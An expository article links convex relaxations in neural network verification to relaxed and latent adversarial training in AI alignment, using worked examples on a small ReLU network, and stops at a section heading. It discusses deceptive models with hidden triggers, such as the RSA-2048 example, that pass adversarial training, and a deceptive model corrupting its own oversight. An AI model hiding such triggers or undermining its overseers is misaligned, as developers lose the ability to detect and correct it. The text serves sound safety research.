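# Convex relaxations in neural network verification and relaxed adversaries in AI alignment

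## Worst-case claims about neural networks and the two traditions that relax them

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in some set, including untested ones. Exact proofs usually require too much computation, so most verifiers use a convex relaxation. They enclose all the values the network could compute in a larger, simpler convex set (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points) and prove a bound over that set.

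Relaxed adversarial training is a method from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. An adversary, usually another model or a search program, looks for situations in which a model would behave terribly, and the developers train the model to avoid that behavior. The adversary's task is relaxed because it does not have to produce a real input. It can instead alter the model's internal numbers or describe a bad situation.

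Researchers in neural network verification and AI alignment have both relaxed the search for an input on which a network fails. Verification researchers did so to save computation, and alignment researchers did so because some of the inputs they worry about are impossible to construct in advance.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, sums the results, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In verification work that function is most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights. In an image classifier, the first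 list holds the brightness of each pixel, the last holds one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. Large language models also use other operations, but they too pass lists of activations from layer to layer.

Two inputs and two hidden units (units between the input and the output) are enough to show most of the difficulties. Let x1 and x2 each take any value from −1 to 1, and let the network compute

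a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = a1 + a2.

In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) explain their verifier, DeepPoly, with a slightly larger example that contains the same two units and sum.

The maximum of y is exactly 2. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero, which gives four cases. With both units off, y is 0. With only a1 on, y is x1 + x2, which is at most 2 because neither input exceeds 1. With only a2 on, y is x1 − x2, which is also at most 2. With both on, x2 cancels and y is 2·x1, which is again at most 2. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 reaches this maximum, as does every other input with x1 = 1.

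If x1 and x2 are sampled uniformly at random, y averages 2/3, well below its worst case, and only about one input in forty gives a value above 1.9. With two inputs, a few hundred samples will still include some near the worst case. This doesn't carry over to images. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and as Singh and colleagues point out, allowing just two values per pixel gives 2^784 images to try, a number with 237 digits.

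The hand proof does not scale either. Two ReLUs gave four cases, and each additional ReLU can double the count. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that an early exact verifier could take several hours on one example for a network with 300 units and five inputs.

### What a worst-case claim states

Nearly every claim in this area has the form "for every x in the input set X, the output f(x) of the network f satisfies a given property." This full statement is called the specification. For the two-unit network, X is the square of allowed inputs, and a specification might require y ≤ 2.5 for every input in X. For an image classifier, X is typically the set of all images that differ from a given photograph by at most some small amount ε in each pixel, and the property is that the correct label keeps the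 highest score.

The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network can produce for inputs x in X. Geometrically, the specification is true exactly when every point in this set has the property. The reachable set of the two-unit network is the interval from 0 to 2, so the specification y ≤ 2.5 is true and y ≤ 1.9 is false.

An average-case claim is about how often a network errs on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test data. One bad input barely changes that error rate, but it refutes a worst-case claim. An average-case claim can therefore hold while a worst-case claim fails, even when nobody is attacking the system. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that, on average, navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people do. When the researchers searched for mazes that would defeat these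 agents, they found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal.

A program that checks a specification can give three answers: the property holds, here is a counterexample, or unknown. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, use two words to grade such programs. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question one way or the other. Suppose a verifier works with an enclosure of the two-unit network's reachable set that stretches up to 3. It cannot prove y ≤ 2.5, though the statement is true, and it has to answer "unknown". That verifier is sound and incomplete. One that reported y ≤ 1.9 as proved would be unsound, and its proofs would be worth very little. (Usage varies somewhat. *No Soundness in the Real World*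 (2025), for instance, defines completeness only as proving every property that is true.)

The scoring rules of the field's annual competition suggest how much soundness matters to the people who build these tools. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample, which the organisers can check by running the network once. Checking that no counterexample exists anywhere in the input set is much harder, and Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

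### From fooled image classifiers to certificates

The verification tradition in its present form owes much to the discovery of a weakness in image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it assign a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of correctly classified photographs, changes too faint to see made the network label every image "ostrich". They named such altered inputs adversarial examples.

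Random testing would have been unlikely to reveal the problem. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were barely readable, the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero. They attributed this to adversarial examples lying in small pockets of the input space, which sampling around an image rarely hits but optimisation finds easily.

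In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If a score is purely linear and an attacker may change every input by ε, the score can shift by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With hundreds of inputs, many invisible changes can add up to a large shift. The same analysis gave them a way to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to mix them into the training data, a method called adversarial training.

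Researchers then repeatedly proposed defences that other researchers broke. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) list two broken defences, one of them adversarial training against the fast attack, and ask whether this arms race could end. Kohli and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Many models that looked robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones, so the failure of one attack does not show that others will fail.

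Raghunathan and colleagues proposed replacing failed attacks as evidence of robustness with a certificate, a checkable proof that no input in the input set violates the specification. They trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits and bounded the damage any attacker could do. The network's error rate was 4.2% on unaltered test images and provably at most 35% if an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An error rate of 35% is poor for such an easy task, and the proof covers only small pixel changes to a fixed collection of test images. But within those limits it also covers attacks that have not been invented yet, which earlier results based on failed attacks could not do.

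### Why alignment researchers want the same kind of guarantee

In February 2018, days after that paper appeared, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano listed it as an example of one of three possible routes to good worst-case performance: adversarial training, verification, and transparency, which means inspecting a model's internal workings to see under what conditions it would misbehave. He cared about worst-case performance because a powerful system that fails even once may do irreversible damage, so good average performance on the training data is not enough.

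Christiano aimed to rule out failures in which a model uses its intelligence towards a harmful end, while tolerating ordinary incompetence. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), the fullest early treatment of the relaxed approach, follows Christiano in calling the required standard "acceptability". Making an honest mistake or doing nothing of interest is acceptable, but deceiving the people in charge might not be. Acceptability demands less of the model than perfect accuracy, though it is much harder to write down than "the correct label has the highest score".

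Hubinger argues that penalising unacceptable behaviour during training gives only an average-case guarantee, which lapses when the system meets inputs unlike its training data. Even on inputs like the training data, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably through m independent steps of training, and its developers began with no idea how often it would misbehave (a uniform prior over the failure rate). The probability of at least one unacceptable act in the next n steps is then n/(m + n + 1). A model that runs for as many steps in use as it did in training therefore has close to even odds of failing at least once. Hubinger acknowledges that the prior is deliberately pessimistic, but it is worrying that the probability grows with n, because companies run their models for a very long time.

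A deceptive model would be worse still, since it would look for signs of whether it was in training. Hubinger takes an example from Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only when it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors had not been published when the post appeared. The model would pass any amount of adversarial training, because no adversary could construct the triggering input, but the trigger could turn up in ordinary use once someone published the factors. This case motivates relaxing the adversary's task so that it can describe an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without constructing it. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper et al., 2024) relaxes the task differently, by letting the adversary perturb a model's activations directly. Szegedy and colleagues, in the paper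 that named adversarial examples, had already trained a small network on adversarial examples generated at each of its layers. They thought the examples from higher layers were more useful than those made at the input, although they were only trying to improve performance on ordinary test images.

Worst-case guarantees may not always be necessary, since other dangerous technologies rely on very low failure rates. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses this practice as its model of high reliability but finds that alignment researchers cannot compute a comparable number, because they have no base rates, no stable system to measure and no workable list of the ways it could fail. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that rare failures may still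 cause widespread harm, because one failure can spread to many others if a system can copy itself. Neither argument shows that a single mistake by any particular model would be disastrous. The harm from a single failure depends heavily on what people allow the system to do, and a low measured failure rate may well be enough for a model with narrow permissions. But an average seems unlikely to be enough for a general guarantee that covers whatever situations a widely used system meets.

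A verifier usually checks a small neighbourhood of a known input, which can be defined exactly in a line of mathematics. Alignment researchers care about every situation a system might encounter, and nobody knows how to write that set down. Anyone who must make or judge a worst-case claim about a modern language model has to work with an input set somewhere between these two. They need to know what each method proves, how people carry it out, and where it fails. They also need to know whether a sound relaxation could ever be made tight enough, over a large enough input set, to rule out catastrophic behaviour.

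## What an attack, a proof and a relaxed search each establish

Testing a worst-case claim about a network involves two independent choices. The first is whether to consider only the activations that real inputs produce or a larger set that also contains activations no input produces. The second is whether to look for a single point that violates the specification or for an upper bound showing that no such point exists. The four combinations support quite different conclusions.

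| Where to look | Look for a bad point | Prove an upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs only | Attack. Success proves the specification false. Failure proves nothing. | Complete verification. Given enough time, it proves the specification true or produces a real counterexample. |
| An enlarged set | Relaxed search. Success may be a point that no input produces. Failure proves nothing. | Convex relaxation. Success proves the specification true. Failure leaves the question open. |

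The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point in the input set and computes how a small change to each coordinate would affect the loss, a measure of how badly the network performs. It then steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the input set. On the two-unit network, with y itself as the loss, the attack reaches the maximum of 2 from about three-quarters of starting points. At the rest, where x1 is below −|x2|, both units are off and small changes to the input leave y at 0, so the attack never moves. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial training as optimising an under-approximation, because the real worst case is at least as bad as the worst point found and may be much worse.

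A convex relaxation errs in the other direction. Its enclosure contains everything that real inputs can produce, so any bound that holds across the enclosure also holds for real inputs. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) encloses all the final-layer activations that an attacker could cause with changes to the input of a permitted size. The method catches every adversarial example of that size, but it may also flag harmless images. How often it does so depends on the network as well as the method. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) report in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that each earlier relaxation gave loose bounds on any network not trained against it.

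### A latent search on the two-unit network

Latent adversarial training uses the remaining combination, a search for bad points among activations that need not come from an input. Developers run a real input through the early part of the network. An adversary then perturbs the resulting activations by a limited amount, using gradient search to make the final output as bad as possible. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. The activations the adversary can reach form the latent ball, whose radius is the size of the largest perturbation allowed.

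Suppose the early part of the two-unit network computes a1 and a2, and the later part adds them. At the input x = (0, 0), both activations are 0. If the radius r limits the change to each coordinate, the latent ball is a square in which a1 and a2 each range from −r to r. The real inputs produce a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), because neither activation is ever negative and their sum never exceeds 2.

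With a radius of 0.5, the worst point the adversary can reach is (0.5, 0.5), where y = 1. The search therefore finds no violation of the specification y ≤ 1.5. The specification is still false, because the real input x = (1, 0) produces the activations (1, 1), which lie outside the ball, and gives y = 2.

With a radius of 2, the adversary reaches (2, 2), where y = 4. The bound y ≤ 2.5 is true, but this point appears to refute it. No allowed input produces (2, 2), because that would require x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2, which gives x1 = 2, and x1 can be at most 1. Allowed inputs can produce only one-eighth of the ball by area.

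So the same kind of search missed a real violation at one radius and reported a false one at another. A radius above 0.75 and no greater than 1.25 would have given the right verdict on both specifications, but choosing it requires knowing the true maximum, which the search was supposed to find. Using more starting inputs can catch missed violations but doesn't prevent false ones. Starting from x = (1, 0), a search with radius 0.5 reaches (1.5, 1.5), where y = 3, so it catches the violation of y ≤ 1.5 but also wrongly refutes y ≤ 2.5.

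*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* notes that real inputs cannot induce every latent state, and treats this as an advantage of the method, since an altered activation may expose a failure whose trigger nobody has found. To keep the adversary away from irrelevant activations, the researchers also clip the altered activations to the smallest and largest values in the current batch. This would not remove the false alarm on the two-unit network, because clipping limits each unit separately and does not enforce the relation between them that rules out (2, 2). For example, a batch containing x = (1, 1) and x = (1, −1) produces the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), so clipping allows each unit to reach 2 and therefore still permits (2, 2).

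Training on a false alarm can restrict a network's outputs on real inputs. Suppose developers enforce y ≤ 2.5 throughout the ball of radius 2 by shrinking both output weights equally. The weights must fall from 1 to 0.625, which lowers the largest output on any real input from 2 to 1.25. The network loses more than a third of its range, even though it already satisfied the specification. Whether a language model would suffer a similar loss depends on how much of its useful behaviour relies on activations near the false alarms, which would have to be measured.

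### Does a latent failure correspond to a real prompt?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The paper proves that, with probability 1, no prompt reproduces the steered activations exactly.

The main reason is that prompts are sequences of discrete tokens (words or parts of words). They can be counted, so the activations they produce are scattered points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation has no chance of landing exactly on one of them. The proof assumes randomly initialised weights and smooth activation functions, and uses an earlier result to show that the argument still holds after a finite amount of training. It covers the usual steering vectors, which are differences between average activations on two sets of prompts.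 Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one position in the text, but the match would almost surely fail at the next position.

The theorem is about exact equality, which limits what it implies about safety. If an activation were moved by a billionth, no prompt could produce it exactly either, yet the model would behave just as before. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can come to a steered activation. They tested it indirectly, though, on three small open models with an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one token at a time. The algorithm recovered the original prompt from natural activations. With steered activations, it found no match at the first token for any model or prompt, and the nearest candidates were usually the tokens of the original prompt.

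In another experiment they put examples of compliance with harmful requests into the prompt of a model with about a billion parameters. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been without examples. The model could therefore produce similar bad behaviour with different activations. A failure found by altering activations does not show that a prompt can cause it, and users may still encounter the behaviour even if no prompt reproduces those activations.

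The effect of the radius may also be less smooth than the two-unit example suggests. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations sit in separate basins and that successive layers pull a slightly perturbed activation back towards a natural one. Steering would then work by pushing activations from one basin into another. If this is right, a latent adversary with a small radius may have no effect because later layers correct the perturbation, while one with a slightly larger radius may produce an entirely different behaviour. The suitable radius may also differ between inputs.

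### Two conditions for a latent certificate

A latent search could become a proof if it met two conditions.

1. Containment: the set of activations searched must include every activation that an input in the input set can produce.
2. An upper bound: the method must prove that the output is no worse than some value everywhere in that set, instead of reporting the worst value it happened to find.

Write R for the activations that real inputs produce, S for the set being searched, and U for the proved bound. Then

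worst output over R ≤ worst output over S ≤ U.

Containment gives the left-hand inequality and the upper bound gives the right-hand one. If U satisfies the specification, so does the output on every real input. A gradient search instead gives L, the worst output it found in S. This shows only that L ≤ worst output over S, so L is not an upper bound on the worst output over either S or the real inputs.

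The ball of radius 0.5 around (0, 0) leaves out the real activation (1, 1), so even an exhaustive search of the ball would prove nothing about the whole input set. The ball of radius 2 contains the whole triangle of real activations. Inside it, a1 and a2 are each at most 2, so their sum is at most 4. This is a valid certificate for y ≤ 4, but it is too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5.

Some certified-training methods meet one condition and deliberately drop the other. Mao and colleagues pass a set of inputs through the early layers using interval bounds, which give each activation a guaranteed lower and upper limit. The resulting box contains everything the real inputs can produce at that layer, so containment holds. They then run a gradient search inside the box to estimate the worst output of the remaining layers. The box makes the estimate too pessimistic and the search makes it too optimistic,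 so the two errors partly cancel. In their comparison on a small image classifier, the estimate's average error was about a fifth of the best earlier method's. The smaller error helps with training, but they call the method unsound and need a separate verifier to certify the finished network.

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev) uses the verifier during training. At each iteration, the verifier tries to certify the network with a convex relaxation, while an adversary searches that relaxation for points that make the proof fail. The adversary may find activations that no input produces, such as (2, 2), but training against them is useful here because they prevent the verifier from completing a proof.

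Latent adversarial training, as alignment researchers practise it, meets neither condition for a proof. They usually choose the radius by trying several values and comparing the model's performance, and gradient search cannot give an upper bound on the maximum. It can still be a good training method, since its purpose is to improve behaviour on unforeseen inputs. But withstanding a latent attack is the same general kind of evidence as passing a test.

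### How a stronger adversary makes a shorter proof

In 2018, Christiano used duality to explain how giving an adversary impossible moves could help prove that a system is safe. Duality is an idea from optimisation that pairs each search problem (the primal) with another problem (the dual), whose solutions limit how well the search can do. If the primal problem is to find an input on which a model behaves badly, the most direct dual solution is a list of every possible input with a check that the model behaves well on each. This list is exponentially long, and the adversary's search is correspondingly hard.

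A proof system shortens the list of cases by ignoring some of the distinctions between them. The adversary can exploit the ignored distinctions, which allows more attacks and makes a successful one easier to find. A proof that no attack succeeds may also be much shorter.

In the two-unit network, relaxation shortens the proof but loosens the bound. The exact proof that y ≤ 2 took four cases, and the number of cases can double with each extra unit. A much shorter proof, using only the facts that a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 2, adds them to get y ≤ 4 and grows by one line per extra unit. But it allows the adversary to use any activations consistent with those two facts, including (2, 2). Since y = 4 at that point, no argument from those facts alone can prove a smaller bound. A tighter relaxation that keeps some of the connection between a1 and a2 excludes (2, 2) and lowers the bound to 3.

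Christiano gave other examples. Some proofs based on linear programming correspond to an adversary that attacks an extrapolation of the model instead of the model itself. Sum-of-squares proofs show that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For these proofs, the adversary may offer a pseudo-distribution, which is a set of averages that passes certain consistency checks for a probability distribution over attacks, even if no such distribution exists.

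All of these still need a specification that can be checked even when the adversary chooses activations that no input could produce. This is easy for y ≤ 2.5, because the check is simple arithmetic. It is much harder if the property is "the model does nothing catastrophic" and a human overseer judges it by reading what the model wrote in a particular situation, because impossible activations don't correspond to any situation the overseer could read about.

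Christiano suggested starting from the overseer. Developers would take a checker that can recognise catastrophic behaviour on real inputs, extend it to judge the relaxed adversary's moves, and train the model against an adversary that tries to trigger the checker. Christiano called this "verification" without specification. His quotation marks around "verification" are apt because the dual would no longer be a traditional certificate and would instead have what he described as a subtle statistical meaning. Nobody would have written down the property, so the conclusion could be no better than the checker's extended judgements.

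The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since pursued a related idea. Researchers would build an estimator of how often a model will cause catastrophe, one that stays accurate even when the model is under pressure to fool it. They would then train the model until the estimated rate is acceptably small. Such an estimator would be extremely valuable, but the true rate could still be higher than its estimate.

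### Describing a situation instead of altering an activation

The other relaxed adversary describes a situation in words. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* treats each description, or pseudo-input, as a predicate, a condition that an input can meet or fail. Examples are "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" and "the input is dated 2030". The adversary may not know whether any input meets the condition. Hubinger's 2019 example was an input containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at a time when nobody knew whether such a proof existed.

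Christiano placed two requirements on the set of pseudo-inputs. It must remain feasible for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and the adversary must be able to find one on which the model misbehaves if any exist. There is a tradeoff between these requirements, as there is in choosing a radius. If the adversary has very few descriptions to choose from, it may be unable to describe the dangerous situation. If it can use any description, it can choose "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which assumes the failure it is supposed to find. Christiano's version therefore allowed "an input that contains X" and excluded descriptions that assume the failure.

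Hubinger replaces the exclusion with a probability. If α is a pseudo-input, the chance that the model fails on an input it meets in use is approximately

the largest value, over all α, of P(α) × P(failure given α).

P(α) is the probability that an input encountered in deployment satisfies the description α, and P(failure given α) is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on an input that satisfies it. The training penalty is the product of these two probabilities for whichever α the adversary proposes. If one input in ten million contained the factors of RSA-2048 and the model always misbehaved on those inputs, the penalty would be one in ten million. The description that presupposes murder no longer has to be banned, because P(α) should be tiny for a well-behaved model. Most of the difficulty is then in estimating P(α).

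The product can understate the danger even when both probabilities are exact. It equals the probability that α holds and the model fails, which cannot exceed the total probability of failure. Suppose a model has a thousand separate triggers, each of which appears in one in a million inputs, and no two appear together. The model's failure rate is one in a thousand, but a description of any single trigger yields a penalty of one in a million. The approximation is accurate only if some α covers nearly all the failures. The adversary could offer a description as broad as "any input", but using it would require estimating how often the model fails, which was the original problem. Like an attack, the method therefore gives a lower bound on the true risk, and the bound is close only if the adversary is good.

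Hubinger obtains the probabilities by amplification, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines as a human answering questions with access to the model. The model therefore helps to oversee itself, and a deceptive model could corrupt the answers. Hubinger suggests, among other options, relying on an earlier version that the developers still trust. The overseer must also judge how the model would behave in situations that nobody can construct. Hubinger hopes it can, because a description of a situation matters only if the model can recognise when it applies, and the overseer should know whatever the model knows.

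Making the overseer uncertain about the model by default is a partial safeguard. The overseer should become confident only if it can understand enough of the model's internal workings. It would then give an opaque model a high penalty, much as an incomplete verifier returns "unknown" when its bound is too loose. Developers would have to find a model that performs well and is transparent enough to convince the overseer. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this the most critical condition.

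Pseudo-inputs and latent perturbations therefore leave different things uncertain. After altering an activation, researchers can run the rest of the network and see what it does, but they don't know whether any input would produce that activation. With a pseudo-input, they know which inputs it describes and can consider how likely those are, but someone has to predict what the model would do. In the RSA-2048 case, a latent adversary might find the change in activations that the factors would cause, and so expose the bad behaviour without anyone knowing which input normally triggers it. An adversary using pseudo-inputs could name the factors as the trigger, but the overseer would have to work out from the model's internals that they would make it misbehave.

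## Computing a sound bound with a convex relaxation

A verifier that uses a convex relaxation meets both conditions for a proof. The set it uses contains every activation that real inputs can produce, and it bounds the output over the whole set. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the input set and write the specification as an inequality.
2. For every ReLU, compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the number going into it.
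3. Replace each ReLU that could be either on or off with a convex region that contains its graph.
4. Find the largest output that these constraints allow, or at least an upper bound on it.
5. Report "proved" if that bound satisfies the specification, and "unknown" otherwise.

The inequality in step 1 is usually linear. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) write it as c·z + d ≤ 0, where z is the list of network outputs, c is a list of weights and d is a constant. The specification y ≤ 2.5 becomes y − 2.5 ≤ 0. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such inequalities, each requiring that one wrong label's score not exceed the right label's score.

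Almost all the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Multiplying by weights and adding a constant turns a convex set into another convex set, which a verifier can describe exactly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) considers several relaxations, of which only intervals lose precision at these linear steps. Many ReLUs can also be described exactly. For every input in the set, a ReLU passes its input through unchanged if l is at least 0 and returns zero if u is at most 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, needs a relaxation. Both hidden units of the two-unit network are unstable, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each range from −2 to 2.

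### Intervals

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest method. It keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network. Suppose a layer computes z = Wv + b, and each entry of v lies between the matching entries of l and u. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. Then

lower limit of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

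upper limit of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A positive weight contributes most when its input is at the upper limit, and a negative weight when its input is at the lower limit. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the limits after a ReLU are ReLU(lower limit) and ReLU(upper limit). The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output.

In the two-unit network, the second unit has weights 1 and −1, so its upper limit is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. The first unit has the same limits, so a1 and a2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Interval analysis therefore proves y ≤ 4 but returns "unknown" for y ≤ 3.5.

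An output of 4 would need the activations (2, 2), which no allowed input produces. Interval arithmetic allows them because it does not track that the two units share their inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the problem with the same weights but no ReLUs. The sum (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) is 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4.

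The error can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks across two graphics processors, and one of their schemes had to use intervals for some hidden units, which gave looser limits than the standard program would have computed. In two benchmark networks for handwritten digits, this shifted the output's lower bound by up to about 6 in the 256×4 network and by up to about 790 in the deeper 256×6 network. The bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by hundreds is unlikely to be tight enough to prove a useful property.

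The interval bound of 4 is also the maximum over the latent ball of radius 2, because the ball and the interval box share the corner (2, 2). But only the box is guaranteed to contain every activation the inputs can produce, because interval arithmetic computes it from the weights and the input set, while someone chose the ball's radius.

Intervals remain popular because they are fast. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre and its radius. A linear layer maps the centre μ to Wμ + b and the radius r to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Bounding the network then takes about as much computation as running it twice.

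Merging the last layer with the specification also tightens the bound. Suppose a classifier built on the two hidden units gives label A the score a1 + a2 + 1 and label B the score a1, and the specification requires that B never score higher than A. If the verifier bounds the scores separately, B can be as high as 2 and A as low as 1, so the bounds allow B to exceed A by 1. If it subtracts the scores first, a1 cancels and B − A = −a2 − 1. Since a2 is never negative, this difference is at most −1, which proves the specification.

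### Drawing a triangle around each ReLU

Plot a ReLU's output a against its input z, for z between l and u. The graph runs along zero from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This triangle relaxation is the starting point of Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. For both hidden units of the two-unit network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality becomes a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two units gives

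y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

Because the inequalities still refer to the inputs, x2 cancels. The triangle relaxation therefore proves y ≤ 3.5, which intervals could not. It still returns "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5, although the true maximum is 2. No method using only these triangles can prove y ≤ 2.5, because at x = (1, 0) they allow a1 and a2 to be 1.5 each, while the network produces 1 for both.

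A relaxation alone cannot show that a specification is false, although it can suggest an input to try. Practical tools therefore combine relaxations with attacks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes a typical sequence for one leading verifier. The verifier first runs projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a bound in a single pass. If that bound is too loose, it splits the input set into smaller pieces and computes a bound for each.

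Maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly, but they are slow for this purpose. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments with networks of at most 500 hidden units, solving the linear program took around five minutes per image on a four-core processor.

The solver also needs l and u for every hidden unit before it can draw the triangles. In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives these limits exactly. In deeper layers, the verifier can treat the number going into a hidden unit as the network's output and bound it with the same method, working forwards one layer at a time. Salman and colleagues note that this can require solving millions of smaller problems, because practical networks can have millions of units.

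Tight limits on a unit's input are worth some effort because they can make it unnecessary to relax that unit. Suppose the two-unit network had another unit after y that computed ReLU(y − 3.5). Interval bounds allow y to reach 4, so the new unit's input could be as high as 0.5, and the verifier would have to treat the unit as unstable. The triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3, so the input is at most −0.5 and the unit is always off. The verifier can then replace the unit with zero without any approximation error.

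### Passing linear bounds back to the input

Linear bound propagation avoids the solver by keeping just one straight line above each ReLU and one below it. The best-known version is CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. DeepPoly, the verifier by Singh and colleagues, is mathematically identical, according to Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. For an unstable neuron, the two lines are

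αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable slope α. A slope of 0 gives the constraint a ≥ 0, and a slope of 1 gives a ≥ z.

The verifier then works backwards from the output. Suppose it wants an upper bound on c·a, where a = ReLU(z), z = Wv + b, and v holds the activations of the previous layer. If an activation has a positive coefficient in c, the verifier replaces it with its upper line. If the coefficient is negative, it uses the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. When every unit in the layer is unstable, this gives

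c·a ≤ (sum over positive cᵢ of cᵢuᵢ(zᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ)) + (sum over negative cᵢ of cᵢαᵢzᵢ).

The right-hand side is linear in z. Substituting z = Wv + b makes it linear in v, and the verifier can deal with the previous layer in the same way. After the first layer, only an expression of the form A·x + k remains, where x is the input. If the input set contains every point whose coordinates are within ε of a centre x0, the maximum of that expression is

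A·x0 + ε‖A‖₁ + k,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of A's entries. For a lower bound, the verifier swaps the upper and lower lines and subtracts the ε term instead of adding it.

In the two-unit network, both activations have coefficient 1, so the backward pass replaces both with their upper lines. This gives A = (1, 0) and k = 2. With x0 = (0, 0) and ε = 1, the bound is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, the same as the linear program's.

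Li and colleagues compare the procedure to backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training. Both go backwards through the network and take a similar amount of computation, but this procedure carries linear bounds instead of derivatives. It works for ReLU and any other operation that has a straight line (or, with several inputs, a flat plane) above and below it, including sine, sigmoid and the multiplications inside a language model's attention layers, though these bounds can be loose.

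Linear bound propagation is fast enough for large networks. Zhang and colleagues handled networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope, was faster still, but CROWN certified changes up to 26% larger. Zhang and colleagues found the largest ε they could certify for each image by binary search, since changing ε also changes l and u throughout the network. The certified changes were still very small. For a seven-layer classifier of small colour photographs, they averaged about 0.0017 per pixel. If brightness runs over a range of 1, that is less than half of one step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

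### Choosing the lower slope

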